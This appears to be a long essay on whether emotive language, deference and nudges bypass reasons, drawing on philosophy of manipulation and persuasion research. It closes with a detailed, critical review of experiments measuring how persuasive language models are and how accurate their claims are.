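The defence is that each role leaves a different pattern in the data. If attractiveness is only a cue, it should help strong and weak arguments about equally. If it makes people listen, it should help strong arguments and hurt weak ones. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, describe a 1983 experiment by Puckett and colleagues that found the second pattern. Researchers can therefore test which role attractiveness played after an experiment, but to predict the result they also need to know how much people will think. According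 to the model, a source is most likely to affect attention when motivation is moderate, but nobody has a scale that shows in advance what counts as moderate. The complaint therefore has some force for cases of moderate motivation, but much less for the 1981 experiment, where Petty and colleagues predicted opposite patterns for two groups and largely found them.

### A single route

Kruglanski and Thompson accept most of these experiments but doubt that there are two routes. In their example, Dr Smith, an environmental specialist, says that household appliances shouldn't use freon because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener agrees because she believes that anything that destroys the ozone layer should be banned. Another has no view about ozone but agrees because he believes that experts are right and Dr Smith is an expert. The first listener used an argument and the second a cue, but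 both started from a general belief, added a fact and drew a conclusion. Kruglanski (2020), in *Appreciation and Override Processes in Attitude Change*, extends this analysis to the number of arguments, which is evidence to anyone who thinks that good proposals have many arguments behind them.

Involvement made people rely more on arguments and less on the source. Kruglanski and Thompson argue that this happened because the experiments had confused the kind of evidence with its difficulty. The source was usually described in a line or two at the start, while the arguments were long and came later, so people unwilling to make much effort would use the source. When Kruglanski and Thompson made the information about the source long and complicated, the source's expertise mattered more to involved readers than to uninvolved ones. When they made the arguments short and put them early, even uninvolved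 readers responded to their quality.

Petty, Christian Wheeler and George Bizer replied in 1999 that the elaboration likelihood model had never equated cues with sources or arguments with messages. This is fair, since the cue in the 1984 experiment was a feature of the message. *Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion* also defends the distinction, on the grounds that it helps explain when and how attitudes change and that the single-process theory explains nothing the older model can't.

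Kruglanski and Thompson's results change how we should read the 1981 experiment. It shows that uninvolved students relied on the information that was easiest to use, which in this case was a famous institution's name, but not that they had stopped using evidence. Kruglanski and Thompson's theory explains Berkeley's first kind of case less easily. If a reader shudders at the word "filth" because she has often met it in nasty contexts, it is hard to say what general belief she started from, unless her conditioned response also depends on beliefs, as some psychologists say such responses do.

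### Vigilant listeners

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, thinks this research makes people look more gullible than they are. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) he argues that human communication could not have lasted if it regularly left listeners worse off, so we should expect them to have ways of checking what they hear. They compare a claim with what they already believe, look at the arguments, and ask whether the speaker is competent and means well. Mercier calls this open vigilance. It is "open" because good arguments or a trustworthy source can get people to accept things they would otherwise reject. On his view, a person who has no time to check a message usually keeps her existing opinion.

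The 1981 data are compatible with this, since none of the uninvolved groups differed reliably from the students who had heard nothing. Mercier relies more on studies of mass persuasion outside the laboratory. In 2015, Maja Adena and colleagues found that Nazi radio propaganda increased hostility to Jews in parts of Germany with a history of antisemitism, but reduced it where antisemitism had historically been low. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns. Their best estimate of the effect of canvassing and advertising on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

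However, these failures don't show that people were weighing reasons. Someone who throws away every leaflet from the other party is hard to persuade, but she would throw away a good argument too. It is also unusually hard to change minds in a general election, because most voters use the party label to decide how to vote before any campaigner contacts them. Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to go by. The town's vote on its water also has no party labels.

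## Whether feeling and deference bypass reasons at all

If Kruglanski and Thompson are right, the listener who agrees with Dr Smith because experts are usually right has a reason for her belief. That is awkward for a common moral objection to emotive and deferential language:

1. Persuasion respects a person only when it works by giving her reasons.
2. Emotive and deferential language works by other means.
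3. Emotive and deferential language therefore does not respect the people it persuades.

The demand that persuaders give reasons draws heavily on Kant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes Thomas Hill, who says Kant's duty of respect includes the idea that we should reason with others and not "manipulate them by nonrational techniques". In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) makes a similar distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which deceives them.

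It isn't obvious that persuasion must always give reasons. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend plays on her feelings to stop her. The friend seems to be supporting the woman's own decision, even if another way would have been better. It is even more doubtful that emotive and deferential language works by means other than reasons.

Three more leaflets will help to test it. The first, the true alarm, comes from another town, where old pipes are leaching lead into the water. A resident who has read the laboratory's results writes, "There is poison in your taps and your children are drinking it." The false alarm uses the same words in a town where the laboratory found no lead, and its author, who sells bottled water, knows this. In the goalkeeper's leaflet, a famous goalkeeper correctly tells people that boiling water doesn't remove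 lead. He knows no chemistry, and his fans believe the claim only because he made it.

### Fear as a judgement

Aristotle thought that fear depends on what people believe about their situation. In the *Rhetoric* he defines it as a pain or disturbance that comes from imagining some destructive or painful evil in the near future. People know they will die, he says, but don't worry about it while death seems far off. To feel fear they also need some hope of escape, because fear makes people deliberate and nobody deliberates about what is hopeless. Witte's model of fear appeals, with its judgements of threat and efficacy, is fairly similar. To frighten an audience, a speaker must therefore convince them that something harmful is close, perhaps by pointing out that stronger people have already suffered it, and the audience can dispute each of these points.

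The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum goes further in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001). Following the Stoics, she argues that an emotion is a judgement that something important to a person's own flourishing is at stake and partly outside their control. A father who fears the lead judges that it threatens his children and that their health matters enormously. On this view, we can't ask whether the true alarm moved him by fear or by reasons, because evidence of lead in the tap is a reason to be afraid.

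The usual objection is that fear can persist against a person's own better judgement. A passenger may believe that flying is safe and still grip the armrest in fear. Nussbaum can say that the passenger holds two conflicting judgements, but the passenger seems less confused than someone who believes that the plane both will and won't land in Madrid. Perhaps fear only makes things look dangerous, much as an optical illusion makes a line look longer than it is, even to someone who has measured it.

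That weaker view is enough to challenge the moral objection, since a fear that makes things look dangerous can still be accurate or inaccurate. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson write that an emotion can fit its object in shape and in size. The false alarm produces fear of the wrong shape, because there is no danger. If a reader of the true alarm sells her house over a trace of lead, her fear has the right shape but is far too large. The two alarms use the same words, so the emotive force of "poison" can't be what makes one of them objectionable.

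However, even a fitting fear can distort what people do next. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) imagines officials who use a friendly press to frighten the public before introducing a security bill that will actually enrich the officials' patrons. Frightened citizens give too much weight to safety and too little to everything else, which could happen even if the threat was real.

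The judgement theory also fits Berkeley's habit of passion rather badly. He described people who dread a danger without thinking of any particular harm. They might still be vaguely judging that something bad is near. But if someone shudders at the word "poison" even when she knows the sentence means there is none, it is hard to say what her shudder is a judgement about.

### Why laypeople have to defer

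Locke wanted people to get truth from proofs and arguments rather than from respect for another man. John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that even scientists can't live up to this. He discusses a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the whole experiment alone, and many would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in it. If people can know only what they have proved for themselves, nobody knows what the paper reports. Hardwig thinks it more sensible to accept that if someone has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, that person has good reasons to believe the claim too. He concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself.

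This only helps a layperson who can recognise an expert. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, independent assessments of each one (including by those who award credentials), signs of bias or self-interest, and each one's track record.

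Each kind of evidence has its difficulties. A voter may not understand what two toxicologists say about enamel, but she might notice that only one keeps answering the other's objections. Twenty more toxicologists on one side add little if they are only repeating what their teacher told them. Goldman is most hopeful about track records, because people can often check predictions they could never have made. Someone who knows no astronomy can see whether an eclipse came on time. But a prediction about the effects of drinking water may take thirty years to check.

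The philosopher Neil Levy thinks that weighing what people tell us according to who they are is part of reasoning. He proposes in *Nudges in a post-truth world* that a process belongs to reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation. We probably have mechanisms for weighing testimony because they helped our ancestors deliberate better. He admits that such mechanisms may help only in the domains they evolved for, which are often hard to identify.

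Copying successful people is a good policy for someone learning to keep goal, but fans who believe the goalkeeper's leaflet are applying that policy to chemistry. They have none of Goldman's five kinds of evidence that he knows about lead. A reader who believed the same thing because a water laboratory had published it would have at least two or three.

How quickly someone defers doesn't show whether they have reasons for it, either. Berkeley thought that Aristotle's name made some people submit before they had thought about the man at all. But a scholar might accept Aristotle's logic immediately because he had spent years checking it and found it reliable. A better test is whether someone still defers to Aristotle after learning that he was wrong about falling bodies.

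### Loaded words as short arguments

Stevenson treated a word's emotive meaning as a tendency to cause feelings. The argumentation scholars Fabrizio Macagno and Douglas Walton think loaded words also have a logical side. *The Argumentative Uses of Emotive Language* (Macagno and Walton, 2010) gives the example "Bob is a bloody criminal". The speaker assumes a fact, perhaps that Bob killed John, and a value, that killing John was bad, and uses them to judge Bob. A listener can ask what Bob did and whether it was really so bad.

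Macagno and Walton conclude that emotive words are often reasonable, and even necessary, when people argue about values. Speakers misuse such words when the words make assumptions harder to question, or hide that there is anything to question. Macagno and Walton borrow an example from Cicero, in which a prosecutor rages at the scandal of the feeble Ulysses killing Ajax, the bravest of men, although the court has not yet decided whether he did.

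In *Emotive Meaning in Political Argumentation* (2019), Macagno and Walton apply this approach to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Trump said that the world was using the United States as a "dumping ground". They take the phrase to imply that migrants are rubbish and that other countries have wronged Americans by leaving it on their property. It encourages contempt for migrants and anger at those countries. A listener can reject either claim, and would probably find this easier once someone had written both down.

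Macagno and Walton (2008), in *The Argumentative Structure of Persuasive Definitions*, had already given a similar analysis of persuasive definitions, treating them as arguments from classification and from values. For example, the resident who redefined "pure" was arguing that pure water has nothing added, that the council's water has something added, and that people should prefer pure water. She stated her definition, but Macagno and Walton (2014), in *What Our Words Hide*, consider it more powerful to take a definition for granted, as if everybody already accepted it. To object, a listener has to interrupt the conversation and reopen a question that seemed closed.

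The analysis works well for the alarms. "Poison" implies that the water contains enough of something to do harm, and a reader can test that by asking how much lead the laboratory found. No equally simple analysis works for "filth". The goalkeeper's leaflet seems to depend on the premise that great goalkeepers know about lead, which hardly any of his fans would accept if they saw it in print.

This suggests a weakness in the whole approach. Philosophers can supply premises for almost any influence afterwards, but that doesn't show that the listener reasoned from them. Macagno and Walton themselves concede that an abstract model of the argument can't explain why emotive words are so effective. Macagno's *What we hide in words* combines the logical analysis with the quick, rule-of-thumb thinking that emotions set off. It is therefore still a question for psychologists whether a voter who flinches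 at "dumping ground" has followed an argument or merely reacted.

In *The Politics of Language* (2023), David Beaver and Jason Stanley attack a different assumption that usually lies behind the moral objection, that emotive language has a neutral alternative which gives only the facts. They argue that this ideal is a mistake because every word has what they call resonances, which are associations with the practices, feelings and groups of people that have usually accompanied its use. If the council calls the lead a "contaminant" instead of a "poison", it avoids causing panic, but the word's association with calm official reports may leave readers too calm about lead.

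Beaver and Stanley are surely right that "contaminant" isn't neutral. But even if no word is perfectly neutral, it doesn't follow that all words are equally loaded. Beaver and Stanley also think some ways of influencing people are unacceptable. They are particularly worried about speech that affects people in ways it conceals from them, which they call hustle.

### Berkeley's defence of "grace"

Berkeley returned to language without ideas in *Alciphron* (1732), a dialogue in defence of Christianity. The free-thinker Alciphron complains that the word "grace" gives him no idea, so the doctrine of grace is nonsense and nobody can believe it. Euphranor, who speaks for Berkeley, asks him about "force" in physics. Alciphron defines it as whatever in bodies produces motion, but he can't form an idea of it apart from the motions either. Yet he wouldn't call mechanics nonsense, because people use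 it to design machines and predict where the stars will be.

So Euphranor argues that words can be meaningful because they guide action, even if they convey no ideas. They may do this by giving people rules to follow, as "force" does, as well as by stirring their passions. This goes beyond section 20 of the Introduction, where Berkeley was mainly concerned with passions. He also describes a practical kind of assent, shown in what a person wills and does. By that measure, a mother who stops using the tap has assented to the true alarm, even if she couldn't say what lead does to the body.

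Berkeley says that such doctrines can be "useful and true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on his theory of meaning takes this to mean that they guide people rightly, in that following them produces good results. This defends the true alarm reasonably well, but it defends the goalkeeper's leaflet equally well, since his fans will also stop relying on boiled water. It would also defend the bottled-water seller's lie if readers happened to avoid some other chemical that nobody had tested for. Berkeley gives good grounds for thinking that words without ideas can have meaning and value, but this leaves open whether they give the hearer a reason.

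### Nudges

Levy's boldest claim is about nudges, which seem even further from argument. A nudge is a change to the setting in which people choose, such as enrolling employees in a pension scheme unless they opt out. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), Levy argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms designed to respond to just that kind of reason. Opponents and supporters of nudges have mostly assumed the opposite, that nudges bypass reasoning, and disagreed over whether that matters.

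Craig McKenzie and colleagues reported in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006) that people tend to take a default as a recommendation. An employee who stays enrolled in a pension plan because she presumes that someone who understands pensions chose the default is relying on testimony, even though nobody has spoken to her.

Levy's idea also complicates one of Gorin's examples. A doctor has already decided not to give an expensive treatment to a frail ninety-year-old patient who insists on having it. He tells her that 10% of patients don't survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do, and she declines. Gorin thinks the doctor exploited a bias in how people respond to such figures. Someone who agrees with Levy could say that she correctly understood the gloomier wording as a recommendation against the treatment. But she would not have learned from it that the doctor had already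 decided, or that he wanted to save the treatment for someone younger.

Not everyone thinks that nudges leave a person's judgement intact. Parmer, in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, analyses a nudge as a feature of the environment that lets people's dispositions to use particular heuristics take effect. He uses this analysis to clarify the worry that nudging undermines a person's ability to reason well. Geoff Keeling objected that Levy had not shown that nudges respect people's autonomy when they are intended to make people more receptive to evidence. Levy (2017), in *Nudges to reason*, answered that Keeling had shown at most that such nudges may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways and circumstances.

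But those circumstances matter, because the habit of trusting defaults that served the employee well can also work against people. An energy company can make its most expensive tariff the default, and customers may stay on it because they take the default as advice. Levy's claim is about well-designed nudges. Even if he is right about the mechanism, it doesn't follow that everyone who triggers it has supplied a good reason.

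### Rival accounts of manipulation

Philosophers who try to define manipulation run into the same problems. Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry and defends one of the competing accounts, explains why it is hard to define manipulation as "bypassing reason". If the phrase means skipping a person's deliberation altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then even guilt trips don't count as manipulation. If it means any non-rational influence, then graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview both count. We could treat some appeals to emotion as rational, but we would then have to say which ones, which is the question we started with.

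One alternative is to define manipulation as hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities as decision-makers. If we extend this definition to print, the true alarm is not manipulative, because any reader can see that its author wants to frighten her and why. The false alarm is manipulative, because its author conceals both the test results and his business. The goalkeeper's leaflet is harder to judge. His fans may not realise that they are persuaded only by their admiration for him, but they could easily find out by asking themselves how he would know.

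Critics of this account point to nagging and peer pressure, which seem manipulative even though they are obvious. A defender can reply that someone who knows she is being nagged can take that into account when she decides, so nagging is pressure rather than manipulation. That reply seems too simple to me, because people give in to persistent children even when they know they are being nagged.

Noggle's own account, from 1996, concerns the state in which influence leaves its target. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals. The seller of bottled water tries to cause a false belief and an unfitting fear, while the writer of the true alarm does neither. The goalkeeper's fans end up with a true belief but give weight to something irrelevant. If the leaflet's publisher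 knew this and chose him anyway, the leaflet is probably manipulative on Noggle's account.

Noggle judges the fault by the influencer's own standards, whereas others use an objective standard. The choice matters when someone raises a false alarm because she has honestly misread the laboratory's report. The fear she gives her neighbours is groundless, but she believes she is helping them see a real danger.

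Gorin argues that a manipulator needn't leave anyone with a faulty belief or feeling. In one of his cases, a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie and first spends two months winning her trust with sensible advice, sound arguments and claims that she can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Everything she came to believe was well supported, yet if she read about the plan in his diary, she would reasonably feel that he had manipulated her all along. Simon's contrast between inspectable reasons and deception is hard to apply to this case, because she could have inspected every reason he gave her.

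Gorin's explanation is that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is good, and good reasons often work. He later proposed that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. On this proposal, it matters what each leaflet writer would have done if the facts had been different. The writer of the true alarm would have written nothing if the laboratory had found no lead, whereas the seller wrote his leaflet anyway. If the goalkeeper's publisher would have printed whatever he said about boiling, it was not tracking reasons either, even though the claim was true. Noggle's entry raises the fair difficulty that there are many kinds of reason, so an influence might track what is good for a person while ignoring what she herself cares about.

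### If the feeling or the trust were unwarranted

Feeling and deference seem to work through reasons at least some of the time. We can still test whether a particular case bypasses reasons by asking whether the person would have changed her mind even if the feeling or trust had been unwarranted, for example because there was no danger or the source didn't know the subject.

Whether the true alarm bypasses reasons depends on both its author and its reader. The author would not have written it without the laboratory's results, and a careful reader would calm down if the council published new results showing that the water was safe. A credulous reader would stay afraid. He is right to be afraid, but the false alarm would have frightened him just as much, so only the author's honesty protects him.

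The seller of bottled water offers no such protection, because he would distribute his leaflet whether or not the water contained lead. If his readers see the laboratory's results and go back to the tap, he has deceived them, but their fear still responded to evidence. If they believe the results and keep buying his water out of lingering disgust, the leaflet is still influencing them even though they no longer have a reason to avoid the tap.

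The goalkeeper's fans believe something true, but they fail the test because they would have believed him if he had told them instead that boiling removes lead. The friend in Gorin's story also seems to fail, even though she had excellent evidence that her adviser was reliable, because he was building up her trust so that it would persist when he no longer deserved it.

The criterion classifies influences by how they work, so meeting it doesn't show that anyone has done wrong. A goalkeeper who repeats a useful fact in good faith hasn't manipulated anybody. An influence can also meet the criterion to a degree, since a correction might remove half of a reader's fear.

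Researchers can test whether feeling and deference bypass reasons by removing the warrant for a response and measuring how much of the response remains. The conditioning experiments by Baeyens, Sweldens and their colleagues came close to this, and the feeling survived in some cases but not in others. The timing of the measurement also matters, because a label that discredits a source can lose its effect. The same reader might discount a claim on the day she learns that its source is unreliable, but be persuaded by it a few weeks later.

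## What makes language models persuasive

The resident could ask a language model to frighten her neighbours, cite a famous name, tell a moving story or supply facts. In what are probably the largest experiments on the question so far, models changed people's opinions most when researchers told them to supply facts. Many of the supposed facts were wrong, and it is still unclear whether people weighed them or were just impressed by how many there were.

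### Eight ways to argue

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues. The published total is 76,977 participants, but many people took part in more than one of the three experiments, so the number of different people was 42,357.

Each participant rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and rated the policy again. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they completed seven, which took about nine minutes. The researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points therefore means the average opinion ended up 10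 points nearer the model's side than in the control group.

Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people's opinions by 6.9 points. A conversation with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more.

Before each conversation, the researchers randomly picked one of eight prompts (sets of instructions). The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The others described strategies, mostly from research on how people persuade one another. The table shows how many points each prompt gained or lost compared with the basic one, and how many fact-checkable claims the models made.

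| Prompt | Instructions to the model | Gain or loss, all experiments | Gain or loss, third experiment | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Use any of the other strategies, or none | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use rhetorical techniques from debates in Parliament | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
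| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the person's own moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Overall, the information prompt moved opinions by 10.60 points and the basic prompt by 8.34. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than giving the model no strategy. This is a little surprising, because deep canvassing has worked for human canvassers on doorsteps. Perhaps a model that spends three of its seven turns asking questions has too few left to argue. People may also find a machine less convincing when it listens sympathetically or tells a story from experience. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore claim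 only that these strategies work less well when current models use them.

The models seem to have followed their instructions. GPT-4o graded 1,000 of the conversations for signs of each strategy, and for every prompt, the strategy it prescribed had the highest average score, though nobody checked these grades by hand.

None of the prompts focused on frightening or flattering people, and the researchers did not vary the wording while keeping the facts fixed. So we can't tell from these results how much a word like "poison" would add to a model's argument.

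### Information density

Prompts that produced more fact-checkable claims were generally more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of these claims in a conversation its information density. They used GPT-4o to count the claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Its counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.30 points in persuasion. Across prompts, the correlation between information density and persuasion was 0.77, but there were so few prompts that the 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the link could be weak or almost perfect.

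These claims need not be reasons. Even the timetable of the lorry that delivers the town's chemical would count as one.

Models also made more claims when the researchers selected replies for persuasiveness without mentioning facts. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the language model wrote 12 possible replies (20 in the third experiment), and the person saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. With two of Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and modify, this added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 and added about one claim per conversation.

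The smaller Llama model gained most, rising 51%, from 5.9 to 9.0 points. That made it about as persuasive as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is thought to be far larger. A campaign with little money could therefore build an effective persuader without a commercial developer's permission. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations produced no reliable gain.

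Model size and personal information mattered less than many people had feared. The researchers estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be 1.6 points more persuasive, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's post-training were 3.5 points apart. Giving models information about the person, such as their initial opinion, age and politics, added only about 0.4 points.

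### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. They counted any claim that scored above 50 as accurate, a fairly lenient standard, and 81% passed. On the sample of messages that professional fact-checkers also rated, GPT-4o's scores correlated with theirs at 0.84.

Accuracy usually fell when persuasion rose. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the two most persuasive models, 62% of claims were accurate with the information prompt, compared with 78% with the other prompts. In the same experiment, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 82% to 72%. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about two percentage points.

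The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Such a system would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at first. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% would be inaccurate. The averages across all conversations were 9.4 points and 5.6 claims, with 16% of claims inaccurate.

This doesn't show that a persuasive model has to be inaccurate. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5 was about as persuasive as the March 2025 GPT-4o (15.5 points against 15.4), and its claims were accurate more often. Training the Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations made them about five percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive. Some claims may be inaccurate because a model that has to produce 25 of them in a few minutes runs out of facts it can state reliably.

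When the researchers told the larger Llama model to invent evidence, it was 0.7 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. This was a weak test of whether falsehoods themselves persuade, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Debaters and canvassers

Early AI systems were, on average, no more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was still true by comparing newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with increasingly strong human opponents. 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine, but some probably suspected a machine when a long reply arrived within a second.

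The models, all using the information prompt, moved opinions by about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. Ordinary people recruited online managed 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants 7.2. A group of 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, managed 8.3, which was 4.6 points less than the models. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

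Many of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI and saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more claims. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

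The researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It had been writing 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's.

The limit cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. People rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, and both ratings fell by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed talking to it fell by about half as much, and they found it more human. The conversations had about as many turns as before, so the AI's lead had not come from keeping people talking longer.

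The AI's advantage therefore probably came from how much it could write in the time. It is less certain that the claims were what mattered, because the limit also made the replies shorter and slower. When Hackenburg and colleagues analysed claims and words together, the number of claims was more closely related to persuasion. This is some evidence that the claims mattered, but the study did not vary claims and words independently.

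### Giving money away

In the last experiment, the researchers worked with a British fundraising firm whose canvassers had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to one of 18 canvassers from the firm, to Claude Opus 4.6, or to an AI that discussed something unrelated. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. The researchers instructed Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

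People who talked to Claude gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. Claude persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more.

Claude's success fits the idea that facts persuade, but the experiment didn't compare factual appeals with any other kind. Participants thought Claude used all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about more than the canvassers did, including stirring emotions and getting people to commit themselves. Perhaps it did use all seven, but people who have just given money may also be inclined to think that whoever persuaded them was good at everything.

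Facts may be less useful for prompting other kinds of action. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's effect on people's opinions could be unrelated to its effect on their behaviour, and in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to act politically.

### Outside a paid survey

Participants in these studies had agreed to discuss an issue and were paid to do so. The conversations in the 2026 opinion experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes. In ordinary life, voters can close the chat, and few people set aside that much time for an AI system to change their mind about transport policy. Hackenburg and colleagues mention preliminary research suggesting that the long, information-filled conversations in which AI persuades best may also be the hardest to bring about.

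Voters also hear from the other side, from their friends and from the news, and the effects fade. In the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The 2026 team questioned people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, when participants received another £1 bonus, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

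The 1.9-point effect still makes it less likely that participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since people have little reason to keep that up for months. An effect of that size could also matter in a close vote if a campaign reached enough people, or reached the same people repeatedly. Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that AI can shift voters' preferences too. But nobody has shown that a campaign using AI conversations can reproduce effects of 10 or 15 points among people who didn't volunteer for a study, and Kalla and Broockman's review of human campaigning gives little reason to expect effects that large.

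### Whether the facts work as reasons

If a model gives voters 25 facts against treating the water, one voter may change her mind because of the figures on stained teeth, and another may change his because there seems to be a lot of evidence. Five facts would have had less effect on both. The second voter resembles the uninvolved students who agreed more with nine arguments than with three.

We can't learn which kind of voter is more common by counting claims. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data fit several explanations. Each claim might persuade people a little more. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. In the first two explanations people respond to the content of the claims, and in the third the number of claims is a cue.

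At first sight, the results on false claims support the third explanation. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups of conversations, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had made things up was only 0.05.

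However, people can reason from a false claim they believe. If a model invents a trial and the results change a voter's mind, the model has deceived her, but she has still responded to what she took to be a reason. These findings show that people are poor fact-checkers, which is understandable when they have 14 minutes to judge 37 claims.

The 2025 data fit a simple counting rule less well. When Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims, more inaccurate claims were associated with less persuasion in two of the four sets of conversations and made no clear difference in the others. With the information prompt, Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation, more than any other model in the third experiment, but only 45% of them were accurate. It moved opinions by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 moved them by 15.5 with 22 claims. If only the number of claims mattered, Grok-3 should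 have been more persuasive than GPT-4.5. Inaccuracy may not be why it was less persuasive, though, since a model that gets its facts wrong may also be worse at explaining why they matter.

The norms prompt gives better evidence that people attend to the content of the claims. In the third experiment, it produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was slightly less persuasive. The debate prompt produced about as many claims as the norms prompt and was two points more persuasive. Presumably, many of the claims under the norms prompt were about how many people support the policy, which may not matter to a voter who wants to know whether the policy would work.

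The debaters' results also fit poorly with the idea that making more claims makes a speaker more persuasive. After coaching, they made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that they went from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed-down AI made 12 and was no more persuasive than they were. Perhaps the debaters chose their facts better, or did more to connect them to the conclusion.

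Another finding fits either view. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew little about an issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4). A cue could explain this, since the less knowledgeable people in Wood and colleagues' study were also impressed by length. But a fact is more likely to be new to someone who knows little, and new information is a good reason to reconsider.

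How long the effects lasted counts slightly against the cue explanation, but it isn't decisive either. Petty and Cacioppo predicted that opinions based on cues would fade sooner. The AI's long, rapid replies may have left people less time to think of objections, so we might expect its effect to have faded faster than the human persuaders' did. Instead, it kept at least as large a share of its original size, 14% compared with 5%. But an effect that shrinks to 14% within months is poor evidence of deep reflection. The fading doesn't rule out reflection, because people may have weighed the facts properly and then forgotten them.

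Because the researchers assigned the prompts at random, we can be confident that the information prompt caused larger changes of opinion. But the prompt probably changed the subject, tone and length of the replies as well as the number of claims. Any of these might have contributed, so we can't attribute the effect to information density alone.

Kruglanski would reply that the number of arguments is itself evidence, which is reasonable when a human advocate has to spend an afternoon finding each fact. But in these conversations the researchers chose the model's side, and the model could probably have produced as many claims for the other side. A voter who relied on the number would therefore have been just as impressed by a bad case.

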